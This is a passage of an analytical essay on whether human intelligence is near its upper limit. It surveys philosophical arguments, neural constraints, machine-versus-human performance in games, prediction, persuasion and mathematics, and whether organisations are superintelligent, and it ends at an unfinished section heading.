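In *Limits of Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. He takes intelligence to be the grasp of how things are, and since reality is limited, there is only so much to grasp. He thinks we have already grasped most of it, perhaps nine tenths. Another species might surpass us somewhat, but never by as much as the Organians, aliens in *Star Trek* who are supposed to be as far above humans as humans are above amoebas. McGinn does think that some things are beyond our reach. His example, taken from Thomas Nagel, is that no amount of clever thinking will tell a person what it is like for a bat to navigate by echo.

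The history of checkers suggests that a player who knows the rules still has much to learn. McGinn assumes the opposite when he compares reality to checkers. The rules fit on a card, but they allow about 5×10^20 positions. Researchers began running computers on the problem in 1989, and only in 2007 could they prove that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. In mathematics, Gödel showed that even the rules can never be complete. Someone who knew all the laws of physics would still have most of chemistry and engineering left to work out.

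The first premise also confuses intelligence with knowledge. Still, McGinn is right that nobody could be a billion times better than us at washing bottles. Many tasks have a ceiling that people reach, but it doesn't follow that all tasks do.

We can't verify the nine-tenths figure because we can't count the truths that remain undiscovered. McGinn asks how much there is left to know in biology, but in 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made a bacterium with only 473 genes, close to the fewest it could live on, and did not know what 149 of them did. The missing tenth might also matter a great deal, just as a reader who knows nine in ten words of a foreign language still struggles with a newspaper.

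### Where natural selection stops

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles argues that evolution stops raising a species' intelligence once it has language. Among social animals, cleverer individuals are better at cheating, which makes large groups unstable. The need for stable groups therefore keeps intelligence low, and chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Language let humans escape this limit, because shared ideas can hold together thousands of unrelated people. Miles says culture then determined how groups formed and behaved, which left natural selection nothing to act on, so people stopped getting cleverer. Miles expects the same of any other species that learned to talk, so aliens might have better technology than ours but would still have an average IQ of about 100.

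This argument assumes that culture ends selection, which is doubtful. In several parts of the world, the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread only after people began keeping dairy animals, because those who had it left more descendants. Culture had changed what selection favoured, and it might similarly make selection favour more intelligence, or less. Even if selection did stop when language arrived, it could stop at different levels of intelligence in different species. A species that had to become much cleverer than our ancestors before it could speak would remain much cleverer.

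Miles describes the limit as a limit on what evolution can produce naturally, but also writes that intellects much higher than ours "cannot exist in this universe". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a species that can edit its own genes or build thinking machines no longer depends on natural selection to improve its minds.

### How far neurons can go

Brains could also be near a limit because of the materials they are made of. The science writer Douglas Fox set out the evidence in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011). More neurons, faster connections or smaller parts might improve a brain, but each has a drawback.

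More neurons usually mean a larger brain, with longer distances for signals to cross. Primates have partly avoided this problem because their neurons stay small in species with larger brains. Fox reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Signals travel faster along wider axons, the fibres that carry them from neurons, but doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses and makes signals only about 40% faster. If that relationship held at all widths, signals ten times as fast would take about a hundred times as much energy. The human brain is 2% of the body's weight and already uses 20% of the calories a resting person burns.

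Ion channels, the protein valves that let electrical charge into a neuron, limit how small its parts can be. Random heat motion sometimes opens a channel. A thick axon has so many channels that one opening by chance makes no difference, but in an axon about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, it can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin, who worked on these calculations, told Fox that axons in the brain's grey matter are pretty close to the physical limit. For the brain as a whole, however, he expected diminishing returns rather than a hard ceiling.

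These limits apply to neurons, but a mind doesn't have to send its signals through protein valves, fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts. Fox notes that transistors also become unreliable when they are small enough for a single atom to matter, but engineers can switch to an entirely different technology. Evolution can only modify what already exists, which the neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert compares to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts. Fox adds that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic arrangement of circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. That may mean evolution has found the best way to wire neurons together, but it isn't evidence about anything built differently.

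### The first level that was enough

The main counterargument explains the level of human intelligence without supposing any limit. Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* points out that civilisation develops much faster than brains evolve. Chimpanzee-like brains took about 5 million years to become human ones, while farming began only about 12,000 years ago. That is 0.24% of the time, too little for evolution to have done much more. If a less intelligent ancestor had been capable of civilisation, it would have started one, and its members would now be asking how intelligent they were. The post concludes that humans have roughly the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires, and that this is unlikely to also be the maximum that the laws of physics allow.

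The timing is less neat than this suggests, because *Homo sapiens* had brains of about modern size some 300,000 years ago and may have been clever enough to farm long before anyone did. Brain size also seems to have levelled off well before civilisation began, perhaps because the drawbacks that Fox describes had grown as large as the benefits. A limit on primate brains could therefore lie just above the threshold of civilisation, but it would be a much stranger coincidence if the limit for every possible mind lay there too. If Miles is right that selection stopped when language arrived, this supports the threshold argument, because our intelligence would have stopped rising when it was sufficient for culture rather than when it reached a maximum.

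Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, says that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the distance between the idiot and a chimpanzee, though it seems large to us. The two men have the same brain parts, and a chimpanzee could not tell which was the genius. If a fairly small change to a primate brain produced the gap between chimpanzees and humans, a further change might produce another gap as large.

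*How Smart Are Humans?*, which its author labels free speculation, questions whether the gap between humans and other primates is one of intelligence. Humans might be only one and a half times as intelligent as other primates but also have an inborn capacity for complex language. Language lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned, which could account for most of what humans have achieved. A species can acquire language only once, so the same leap could not happen again. Machines might then reach the level of human geniuses without gaining godlike abilities.

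The evidence doesn't settle how much of the gap between humans and other animals is due to language. Genie, a girl who grew up in isolation until age 13, never fully acquired a first language and did poorly on tests of mental age, but she had also suffered severe abuse. Some animals learn more generally than people expect. According to Antikythera's *Generality*, bees can learn arbitrary shapes and tell human faces apart, though they need extra time for fine distinctions. But one commenter under *How Smart Are Humans?* asks whether a monkey with perfect communication could learn calculus, which most people would doubt.

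Even if language explains the gap between humans and chimpanzees, there may be plenty of room for improvement. Another commenter replies that human language is a primitive way of passing on knowledge, since it takes decades to train a student to the level of an outstanding scientist, whereas a machine could copy the scientist. The commenter adds that humans are "as stupid as they can be while still taking over the world". The post's author agrees that copying would give machines an advantage, but regards it as different from better thinking. How much thinking could improve depends on how close the brain's methods are to the best that any computer could use with the same resources, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees is poor evidence about that either way.

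It is hard to judge from past human mistakes how close people are to the limit, as one exchange under the post shows. A commenter calls human performance in AI research "abysmal", citing ReLU, a simple component of neural networks. A paper in *Nature* explained one of its advantages in 2000, and the field ignored it for about a decade. The author replies that finding the simplest explanation for a large body of data is computationally intractable, so any reasoner with limited computing power has to take shortcuts, and even an excellent one would often miss things that look obvious afterwards. To find out whether people miss more than they have to, we need tasks where the best possible result is known.

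## How far human performance falls short of the best possible

Headroom is the gap between human performance on a task and the best possible performance on it. If a class averages 80 out of 100 on a spelling test, its headroom is 20. The best speller in the class, who scored 98, has a headroom of 2, so headroom depends on the reference group, just as superintelligence does.

For most tasks, nobody knows the best possible score. But if a machine beats people, the best possible score must be at least as high as the machine's. If *h* is the human score, *m* the machine's and *b* the best possible, then

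*b* − *h* ≥ *m* − *h*

The machine's lead is therefore a lower bound on headroom. It does not show where the ceiling is, because *b* could be slightly above *m* or far above it. If the machine has no lead, people might be at the ceiling, or the machine might be bad at the task.

### Games with a known best result

Careful players already get the best possible result in tic-tac-toe, so they cannot improve. Checkers is much harder, but its best result is also known. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) distinguish three levels of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play but not how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if we also have a strategy that achieves the result from the starting position, and strongly solved if we know the result from every position that can arise.

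Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers. Their computers worked backwards from finished games to find the result of perfect play from each of the 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until the lines of play that mattered reached one of those positions. The resulting strategy never loses. Finding it took an enormous amount of search but little knowledge of checkers.

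Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest checkers player ever, came surprisingly close to perfect play. He lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, while a perfect player would have lost none. His human opponents must have missed some of his mistakes, so this record slightly overstates how well he played. He narrowly beat the program Chinook in 1992, but by 1996 the program was much stronger than any human. Even so, grandmasters had correctly guessed for decades that perfect play leads to a draw. When Schaeffer and colleagues proved this, they compared the main lines of their proof with published human analysis and found only unimportant errors in the human work.

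Chess remains unsolved, but tables now give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. They show a larger gap between human and perfect play than Tinsley's record does. In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Ken Thompson used an early table to defend with a rook against a queen played by Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion. Browne had 50 moves to win from a position that perfect play wins in 31, and he failed. After some study, he tried again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

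### Seeing half the dots

Psychologists can also calculate the best possible performance in some visual tasks. They compare people with an "ideal observer", a mathematical procedure that makes the best statistical use of everything in an image. A person's efficiency is the amount of evidence the ideal observer needs, divided by the amount the person needs to be equally accurate.

The physiologist Horace Barlow (1978), in *The efficiency of detecting changes of density in random dot patterns*, asked people to judge whether part of a pattern of random dots was denser than the rest. Their efficiency reached about 50%, which means they did as well as an ideal observer that saw only half the dots. Suppose one patch contains 100 dots on average and another 120, and the task is to pick the one with the higher average after a brief look. Random variation sometimes gives that patch fewer dots than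 the other. An ideal observer would choose correctly about 91% of the time, the most that any mind could achieve from the same dots. A person with an efficiency of 50% would choose correctly about 83% of the time.

Long practice does not guarantee high efficiency. In *The remarkable inefficiency of word recognition*, Denis Pelli, Bart Farell and Deborah Moore (2003) tested people on faint words in visual noise. Efficiency was inversely proportional to the number of letters, as if readers had to detect each letter separately. Even people who have read for decades don't combine the faint evidence from all the letters as an ideal observer would.

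### Chess and Go

In the 1920s the former world chess champion José Raúl Capablanca feared that the best players would soon draw nearly every game, and proposed a larger board with extra pieces. He evidently thought the masters of his day played almost perfectly.

Computers have since shown that chess can be played far better than the best humans play it. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen first in December 2026 with an Elo rating of 2804, his lowest since 2010. Stockfish 17.1 topped a May 2026 list by CCRL (2026), a group that runs games between chess programs, with a rating of 3792. The 988-point difference corresponds to odds of about 300 to 1, so Carlsen would draw roughly one game in 150 and lose the rest.

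That calculation is rough because the programs in the list play each other and not people, so their ratings are not calibrated against human ratings. Lists of this kind can differ a lot. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one variant of chess and 3829 in another, a difference of 264 points. Even if the May figure were 264 points too high, the odds would still be about 65 to 1.

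Much of Stockfish's lead over human players comes from search, since it examines millions of positions a second, but judgement matters too. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained a neural network to choose moves without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Online ratings use their own scale, but the result suggests that trained judgement can get a machine to about grandmaster level and that search provides the strength beyond that.

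In Go, a stronger player can give a weaker one a head start of extra stones. Before computers overtook them, professionals commonly guessed that they would need three or four stones against a perfect player. In 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the strongest players in the world, and won. Perfect play is therefore probably at least two stones above the best humans. The professionals' guess may have been right or much too low.

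Programs that surpass every human may also be far from perfect. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 games out of 15. Using a plan that another computer program had found, he distracted the Go program while slowly encircling one of its groups of stones. It did not respond to the danger until too late, although many human players would have seen it in time.

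### Guessing the next word

Language models learn by predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people do the same task with passages from the web, showing them the correct token after each guess. People were right 29% of the time, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was right 56% of the time. A model with less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3 also did better than every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, but they did no better than the others.

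Some of the gap may arise because the models split up text in a way unfamiliar to people. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably. Nobody knows the highest possible accuracy, but it must be well below 100%, because even a perfect reader could not know which name a novelist was about to invent.

Language models of that time predicted text better than people, but this is weak evidence of better thinking, since they wrote less coherently. Writing a sensible sentence requires only one good continuation, while predicting text well requires knowing how likely every possible continuation is. That depends on having seen vast amounts of text and remembering how often rare names and phrases occur. The models' main advantages were therefore knowledge and practice.

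### Forecasting hurricanes

The atmosphere is chaotic, which limits how accurately a hurricane's path can be forecast, but nobody knows exactly where that limit is. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared a Google DeepMind model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center up to 6 September 2026. The model's errors in predicting storms' paths were smaller, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead. It predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

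The official forecasters had AI models to help them, which the center has used since June 2025, according to *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026). People with a wide choice of tools therefore did worse at this task than one of the best tools alone. Greater speed would not explain the difference, because the center already had fast computers running physics-based simulations. The model seems to have learned patterns from past weather that the other methods missed, which is arguably better thinking, though only about weather.

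### Persuasion at human speed

Researchers can sometimes test why a machine outperforms people by taking away one of its advantages. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this with persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In text chats, people or AI models tried to persuade strangers to support a British policy, and the strangers rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. The baseline was a neutral chat about something else.

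Ordinary people moved the strangers' opinions by 4.7 points more than the neutral chat did. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models beat them by 4.6. Then 43 debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier chats. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

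The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies of about human length at about human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made in a chat from about 37 to about 12. Across people and AI models, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The AI's lead therefore came mostly from its speed, though matching some of the world's best debaters at their own pace is still impressive.

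In another experiment, strangers could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI model raised donations by 21.3 pence per person relative to a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The researchers did not test a slower AI, so speed may not explain the whole lead. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The changes of opinion in the earlier experiments also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to almost nothing for human persuaders. Persuasion presumably has a limit, because some people will not change their minds whatever anyone writes, but these experiments don't show where it is.

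### Mathematics

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as the number of points grows. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

The AI model Fable helped to refute another old conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is that if a transformation built from polynomials passes a simple test for being reversible near every point, another set of polynomials will reverse it everywhere. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Either the model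 narrowed the search well, or it made a great many well-chosen attempts. Both are closer to better thinking than to the kind of search that solved checkers.

The largest result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Several independent proof checkers had accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one.

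Alpöge guided the work for months, so the result shows what an expert and a machine can do together. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that he credits Anthropic's model Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That suggestion is evidence of good thinking. The proof also required speed, since it is probably longer than all the Lean code people have written, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Broad knowledge helped too, since the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, according to a number theorist cited in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), and few people, if any, know all of that well.

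These results show that it was possible to do better than mathematicians had done without AI, after 80 years of work on Erdős's problem and 167 on Riemann's. They do not show that the machines are close to the best possible performance. Torres reports that written versions of the Riemann proof came to more than 250,000 pages. Nobody knows how short a proof could be, but if a 100-page proof exists, a better mathematician than Alpöge and Claude together might have found it instead.

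### Judging which research is worthwhile

No computer can yet check whether a research project is worth starting the way it can check a proof. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

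The test is small. Agreement on 60% of 92 pairs means about 55 pairs, and tossing a coin would do at least that well about once in 26 attempts. The results are therefore weak evidence that the best model had any skill, and no evidence that newer models are catching up with people.

The scoring also cannot measure how far human judgment falls short of the best possible, because it treats the experts' verdicts as the right answers. A judge with better taste than the experts would lose marks whenever the experts were wrong. To find out who was right, someone would have to carry out both projects in each pair and see which proved more useful.

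*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Verifiable tasks are easier to train machines on, and they also make it easier to prove that a machine has surpassed people. We should therefore expect most of the known room for improvement on human performance to be in verifiable tasks, even if people fall equally short of the best possible in open-ended ones, where human judgement is probably not close to perfect either.

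### How wide the human range is

The distance between ordinary people and the best people gives some sense of how far human performance falls short of the best possible. Yudkowsky places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, which implies that the human range is narrow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes this, at least for the space below the best humans. In one study of laboratories, the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

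The page does not cover how far performance could exceed the human level, but three of the cases above allow a comparison. For chess, the lower human score in the table is a beginner's. For persuasion, it is the average for ordinary people, and for word prediction, it is the lowest among the seven most practised players.

| Task | Lower human score | Best human score | Machine score | Spread between people | Machine's lead over the best person |
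|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Elo) | 800 | 2,804 | 3,792 | 2,004 | 988 |
| Persuasion (points of opinion change) | 4.7 | 9.9 | 13.9 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Next-token prediction (% correct) | 26 | 32 | 56 | 6 | 24 |

In chess, the machine's lead is about half the gap between a beginner and the world's top player. In persuasion, the lead is about three quarters of the range of human skill, and in word prediction it is four times that range.

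But the chess comparison reverses if we use playing strength instead of its logarithm, the Elo rating. If the beginner has a strength of 1, Carlsen has about 100,000 and Stockfish about 30 million. Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is then nearly 300 times the whole human range. The same three players therefore fit both AI Impacts' wide human range and Yudkowsky's narrow one, depending on the scale.

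To avoid this problem, AI Impacts measures the range of human performance by how many years of engineering machines needed to cross it. If the range were narrow, machines should have crossed it quickly. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020) found that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. Checkers also took over 30 years, and in the strategy video game StarCraft, programs took about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, 2020). In classifying photographs, however, machines went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

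AI has also advanced quickly in mathematics. In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues could still cite a set of school competition problems as a task at which some people beat language models. Four years later, a language model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Years are a poor measure of the pace of progress, though, because far more money and computing power went into AI in those four years than in the decades when a few enthusiasts wrote checkers programs.

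The similarity of human brains doesn't settle how wide the range of human ability is either. AI Impacts points out that new harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability whether or not a better brain was easy to build. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't show that adding a part would improve it.

The progress machines made after passing the best people is more informative about how far humans were from the upper limit. If that limit were just above human level, progress should have slowed sharply there. But chess programs passed the world champion in the late 1990s and have since gained roughly a thousand Elo points, so in chess, at least, the best humans were far below the limit.

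## Whether corporations and other organisations are superintelligent

Organisations, like machines, can outperform individual people. Boeing, for example, has designed many airliners, which no engineer could do alone. Some writers conclude that companies, governments and other organisations are superintelligent and have been for centuries.

The argument that organisations are superintelligent has two premises: they pursue goals, as agents do, and they solve problems that no individual could solve. Its conclusion is that an organisation is an agent that far surpasses a single human.

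Kuipers (2012) defends the first premise in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*. A corporation has goals, makes plans to achieve them and uses its resources to carry out those plans. Some of its knowledge is in databases and reports, but most is in the minds and skills of its staff. It reasons through procedures in which somebody proposes a decision and others check it against the company's goals before anyone acts. A large corporation is also a different agent from any of its members. Kuipers gives the example of Apple firing its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs were the same agent.

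Kuipers does not call corporations superintelligent, and thinks they have no imagination of their own and have to rely on people like Jobs for it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, goes further and argues that many organisations have superhuman intelligence and increase it by hiring analysts and buying computers. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute MIRI, doubted that any organisation was better than the best human, or even the median one, at everything humans do, including composing music and proving theorems. The post replies that we should judge an organisation only by the skills its goals require. But by that standard a chess program would be superintelligent too. A better reply is that a company can hire a composer, although it will then compose only as well as the composer does.

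### Go and airliners

Yudkowsky builds on this point in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. A company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would probably have played little better than that player, and would have lost to the world champion. Designing an airliner is different because thousands of engineers can work on different parts at once. Yudkowsky concludes that corporations are strongly superhuman at work that divides into many parallel parts, but that at other work they range from below human level to about the level of a very good human. He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually "strategically dumber than their smartest employee".

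Another test is whether outsiders can spot an organisation's mistakes. If a modern chess program makes a move that looks bad to a grandmaster, the grandmaster should assume that he has missed the reason for it. Nobody trusts companies that much. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that a company's share price often rises as soon as it corrects a mistake that many investors had recognised for years, such as keeping a bad chief executive. The commenter concludes that corporations are not superintelligences.

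This test is a little too strict, because a large company has thousands of critics and some will be right by luck. A mind could also be far better than people at nearly everything and still make an occasional mistake that somebody notices. Another commenter replies that this kind of efficiency is relative, so an organisation might pass the test against one person and fail it against a market. But the test shows that thousands of clever employees don't make a company's decisions thousands of times better than one employee's, or even reliably better.

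### Why 100,000 workers can be little faster than 1,000

Suppose a job would take one person 100 years. Any number of people can share 95 years of it, but the other five are a chain of decisions that each depend on the one before. If *p* is the share of the work that people can divide, and *N* is the number of workers, Amdahl's law gives the most they can gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

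This has the same form as the earlier formula for research that has to wait for experiments. Ten workers would finish the job in 14 and a half years, and 1,000 would finish it in five years and five weeks. With 100,000 workers it would take five years and about eight hours, so adding the last 99,000 would save only about five weeks. The work can never go more than 20 times faster, because hiring doesn't shorten the five years of decisions.

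| Share of the work that people can divide | 10 workers | 1,000 workers | 100,000 workers | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 990 | 1,000 |

These figures assume that communication takes no time. But ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, 1,000 people form about 500,000, and 100,000 people form about five billion. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) connects this with Brooks's law, that adding people to a late project increases communication quadratically. Even much less communication would soon slow the work. If every worker added just one day of explanations and meetings to the project, the fastest team would have about 186 people and finish in six years. A team of 1,000 would take nearly eight years, and a team of 100,000 would take 279 years, far longer than one person working alone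 would need.

Managers arrange people in a hierarchy so that each person deals with only a few others, but each layer then passes on only a summary. If each of five layers passes on 90% of the important information it receives, 59% reaches the person at the top.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* notes that organisations can also use extra people to do more jobs instead of finishing one job sooner. A company can sell coffee in thousands of places at once, to use AISafety.info's example, because baristas in different shops don't have to wait for each other.

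Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, describes the difference in terms of throughput and latency. Throughput is how much work gets done in a given time, and latency is how long one piece of work takes from start to finish. Posting a hard disk delivers a huge amount of data, but none of it arrives until the disk does. Similarly, a company can do far more thinking in a year than any person could, but it could not write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hired. It also cannot react to a surprise faster than its quickest employee, and it usually reacts more slowly.

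### The best of a thousand ideas

A group that cannot divide a problem among its members can still ask each of them for an idea and use the best one. Robert Miles models this by drawing the quality of each person's idea from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten such ideas has an average quality of about 131, and the best of a thousand about 165. (Miles's own figure for a thousand people is about 135, which is too low for this distribution.) If all eight billion people contributed an idea, the best would average about 228. Going from ten people to a thousand therefore adds about 34 points, only slightly more than the 31 gained by going from one person to ten.

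The model overestimates organisations because it treats people's ideas as independent. Colleagues have often read the same books and worked on the same projects, so they tend to miss the same things. If half the variation in quality comes from something they all share, the best of a thousand ideas averages only about 146.

The model also depends on the group recognising the best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. A professional commentator at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. If someone in a company of Go players had suggested it, the others would almost certainly have rejected it. So even if one member has a brilliant idea, the group's decision is limited by how well the others can judge it.

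This limit is weaker when people can test an idea instead of relying on their judgment. Most physicists would once have voted against quantum mechanics, but experiments persuaded them. Engineers can build a rocket that looks wrong and see whether it flies. Testing takes time and money, though, and a company usually can't try two strategies and keep the one that worked.

### Kasparov versus the World

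In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against everybody who wanted to take part. More than 50,000 people voted on the moves. They had a day for each move, suggestions from four talented young players, and a public forum for sharing analysis. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

Good organisation helped the World play much better than its average member could have, and Kasparov had to work extremely hard to win. But voting chooses the most popular move, which is not always the best, and many voters could not judge the analysis. Fifty thousand people with plenty of time still did not surpass one exceptionally good player. The match is weak evidence about how a well-run team of grandmasters would have done, because it was only one game and Kasparov could read the forum too.

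### Small groups in the laboratory

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals in more controlled conditions. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries. The groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts (53%), while the individuals succeeded in 5 of 63 (8%).

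People often cite this result as evidence that discussion makes a group cleverer. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, asked how much of it would occur if the members simply had more chances to succeed. If an individual solves a puzzle with probability *P*, a group of four contains at least one solver with probability

1 − (1 − *P*)⁴

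| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Predicted success of groups | Groups that solved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands and their wives crossing a river | 3 of 21 (14%) | 46% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 0% | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Moving a stack of discs | 2 of 21 (10%) | 33% | 2 of 5 (40%) |

For two of the puzzles, the prediction is close enough that chance could explain the difference. The missionaries puzzle does not fit the prediction, because three groups solved it and no individual did. Lorge and Solomon suggest that one member may find the first half of a solution and another the second half, so together they solve a puzzle that neither could solve alone. That would be a real but small benefit of working together. The study is also tiny, with only five groups, two of which solved all three puzzles and two of which solved none.

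A larger study, by Patrick Laughlin and colleagues at the University of Illinois, found a clearer benefit. They gave 760 students a code in which the letters A to J stood for ten numbers. *Three-person groups best for problem-solving* (Jarrett, 2006) describes the task as working out the code in as few trials as possible. According to Scientific American, groups of three, four or five did better than even the best of the same number of people working separately. Pairs did no better than two people working separately, and groups of five did no better than groups of three. Discussion can therefore help a group of three to five people do better than its best member would alone.

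Groups whose members never talk can also gain from combining their answers. Vercammen, Ji and Burgman (2019), in *The collective intelligence of random small crowds*, gave questions from an intelligence test to online workers and combined their answers by majority vote. FORRT's *Crowd IQ* reports that groups of six scored, on average, one standard deviation above the mean of the general population, which is an IQ of 115. About one person in six scores that high.

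### Do groups have an IQ?

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups that are good at one task tend to be good at others, as is true of individuals. They tested 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. A single factor, called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores on the tasks, and the next factor for only 18%. A group's *c* correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers, explaining about 27% of the variation in those results.

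Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking.

Later work has produced mixed results. A meta-analysis of 22 studies and 1,356 groups supported a general factor, and Carnegie Mellon University reports that how members worked together was about twice as important as their individual skill for predicting it. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that all 22 studies came from the meta-analysis's own research team. Rowe and colleagues tested 29 groups of students and found two factors instead of one. They also cite studies by Bates and Gupta in which the members' average IQ explained around 80% of the differences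 between groups, which contradicts the original result. LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) questions whether the factor appears in groups that meet online.

The factor may also be less useful than it first seemed. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), a meta-analysis of 857 groups, found that its correlation with performance on further tasks was only 0.26, so it explains about 7% of the variation. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalysed the 22 studies and found a hierarchy with three factors, which are collective memory, attention and reasoning.

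None of this shows that groups are superintelligent. *c* only ranks groups against each other, as IQ ranks people, so a high score doesn't measure how far a group is above an individual. The studies that compare groups with individuals find only that small groups do somewhat better than their best member at some tasks.

### Teams of AI agents

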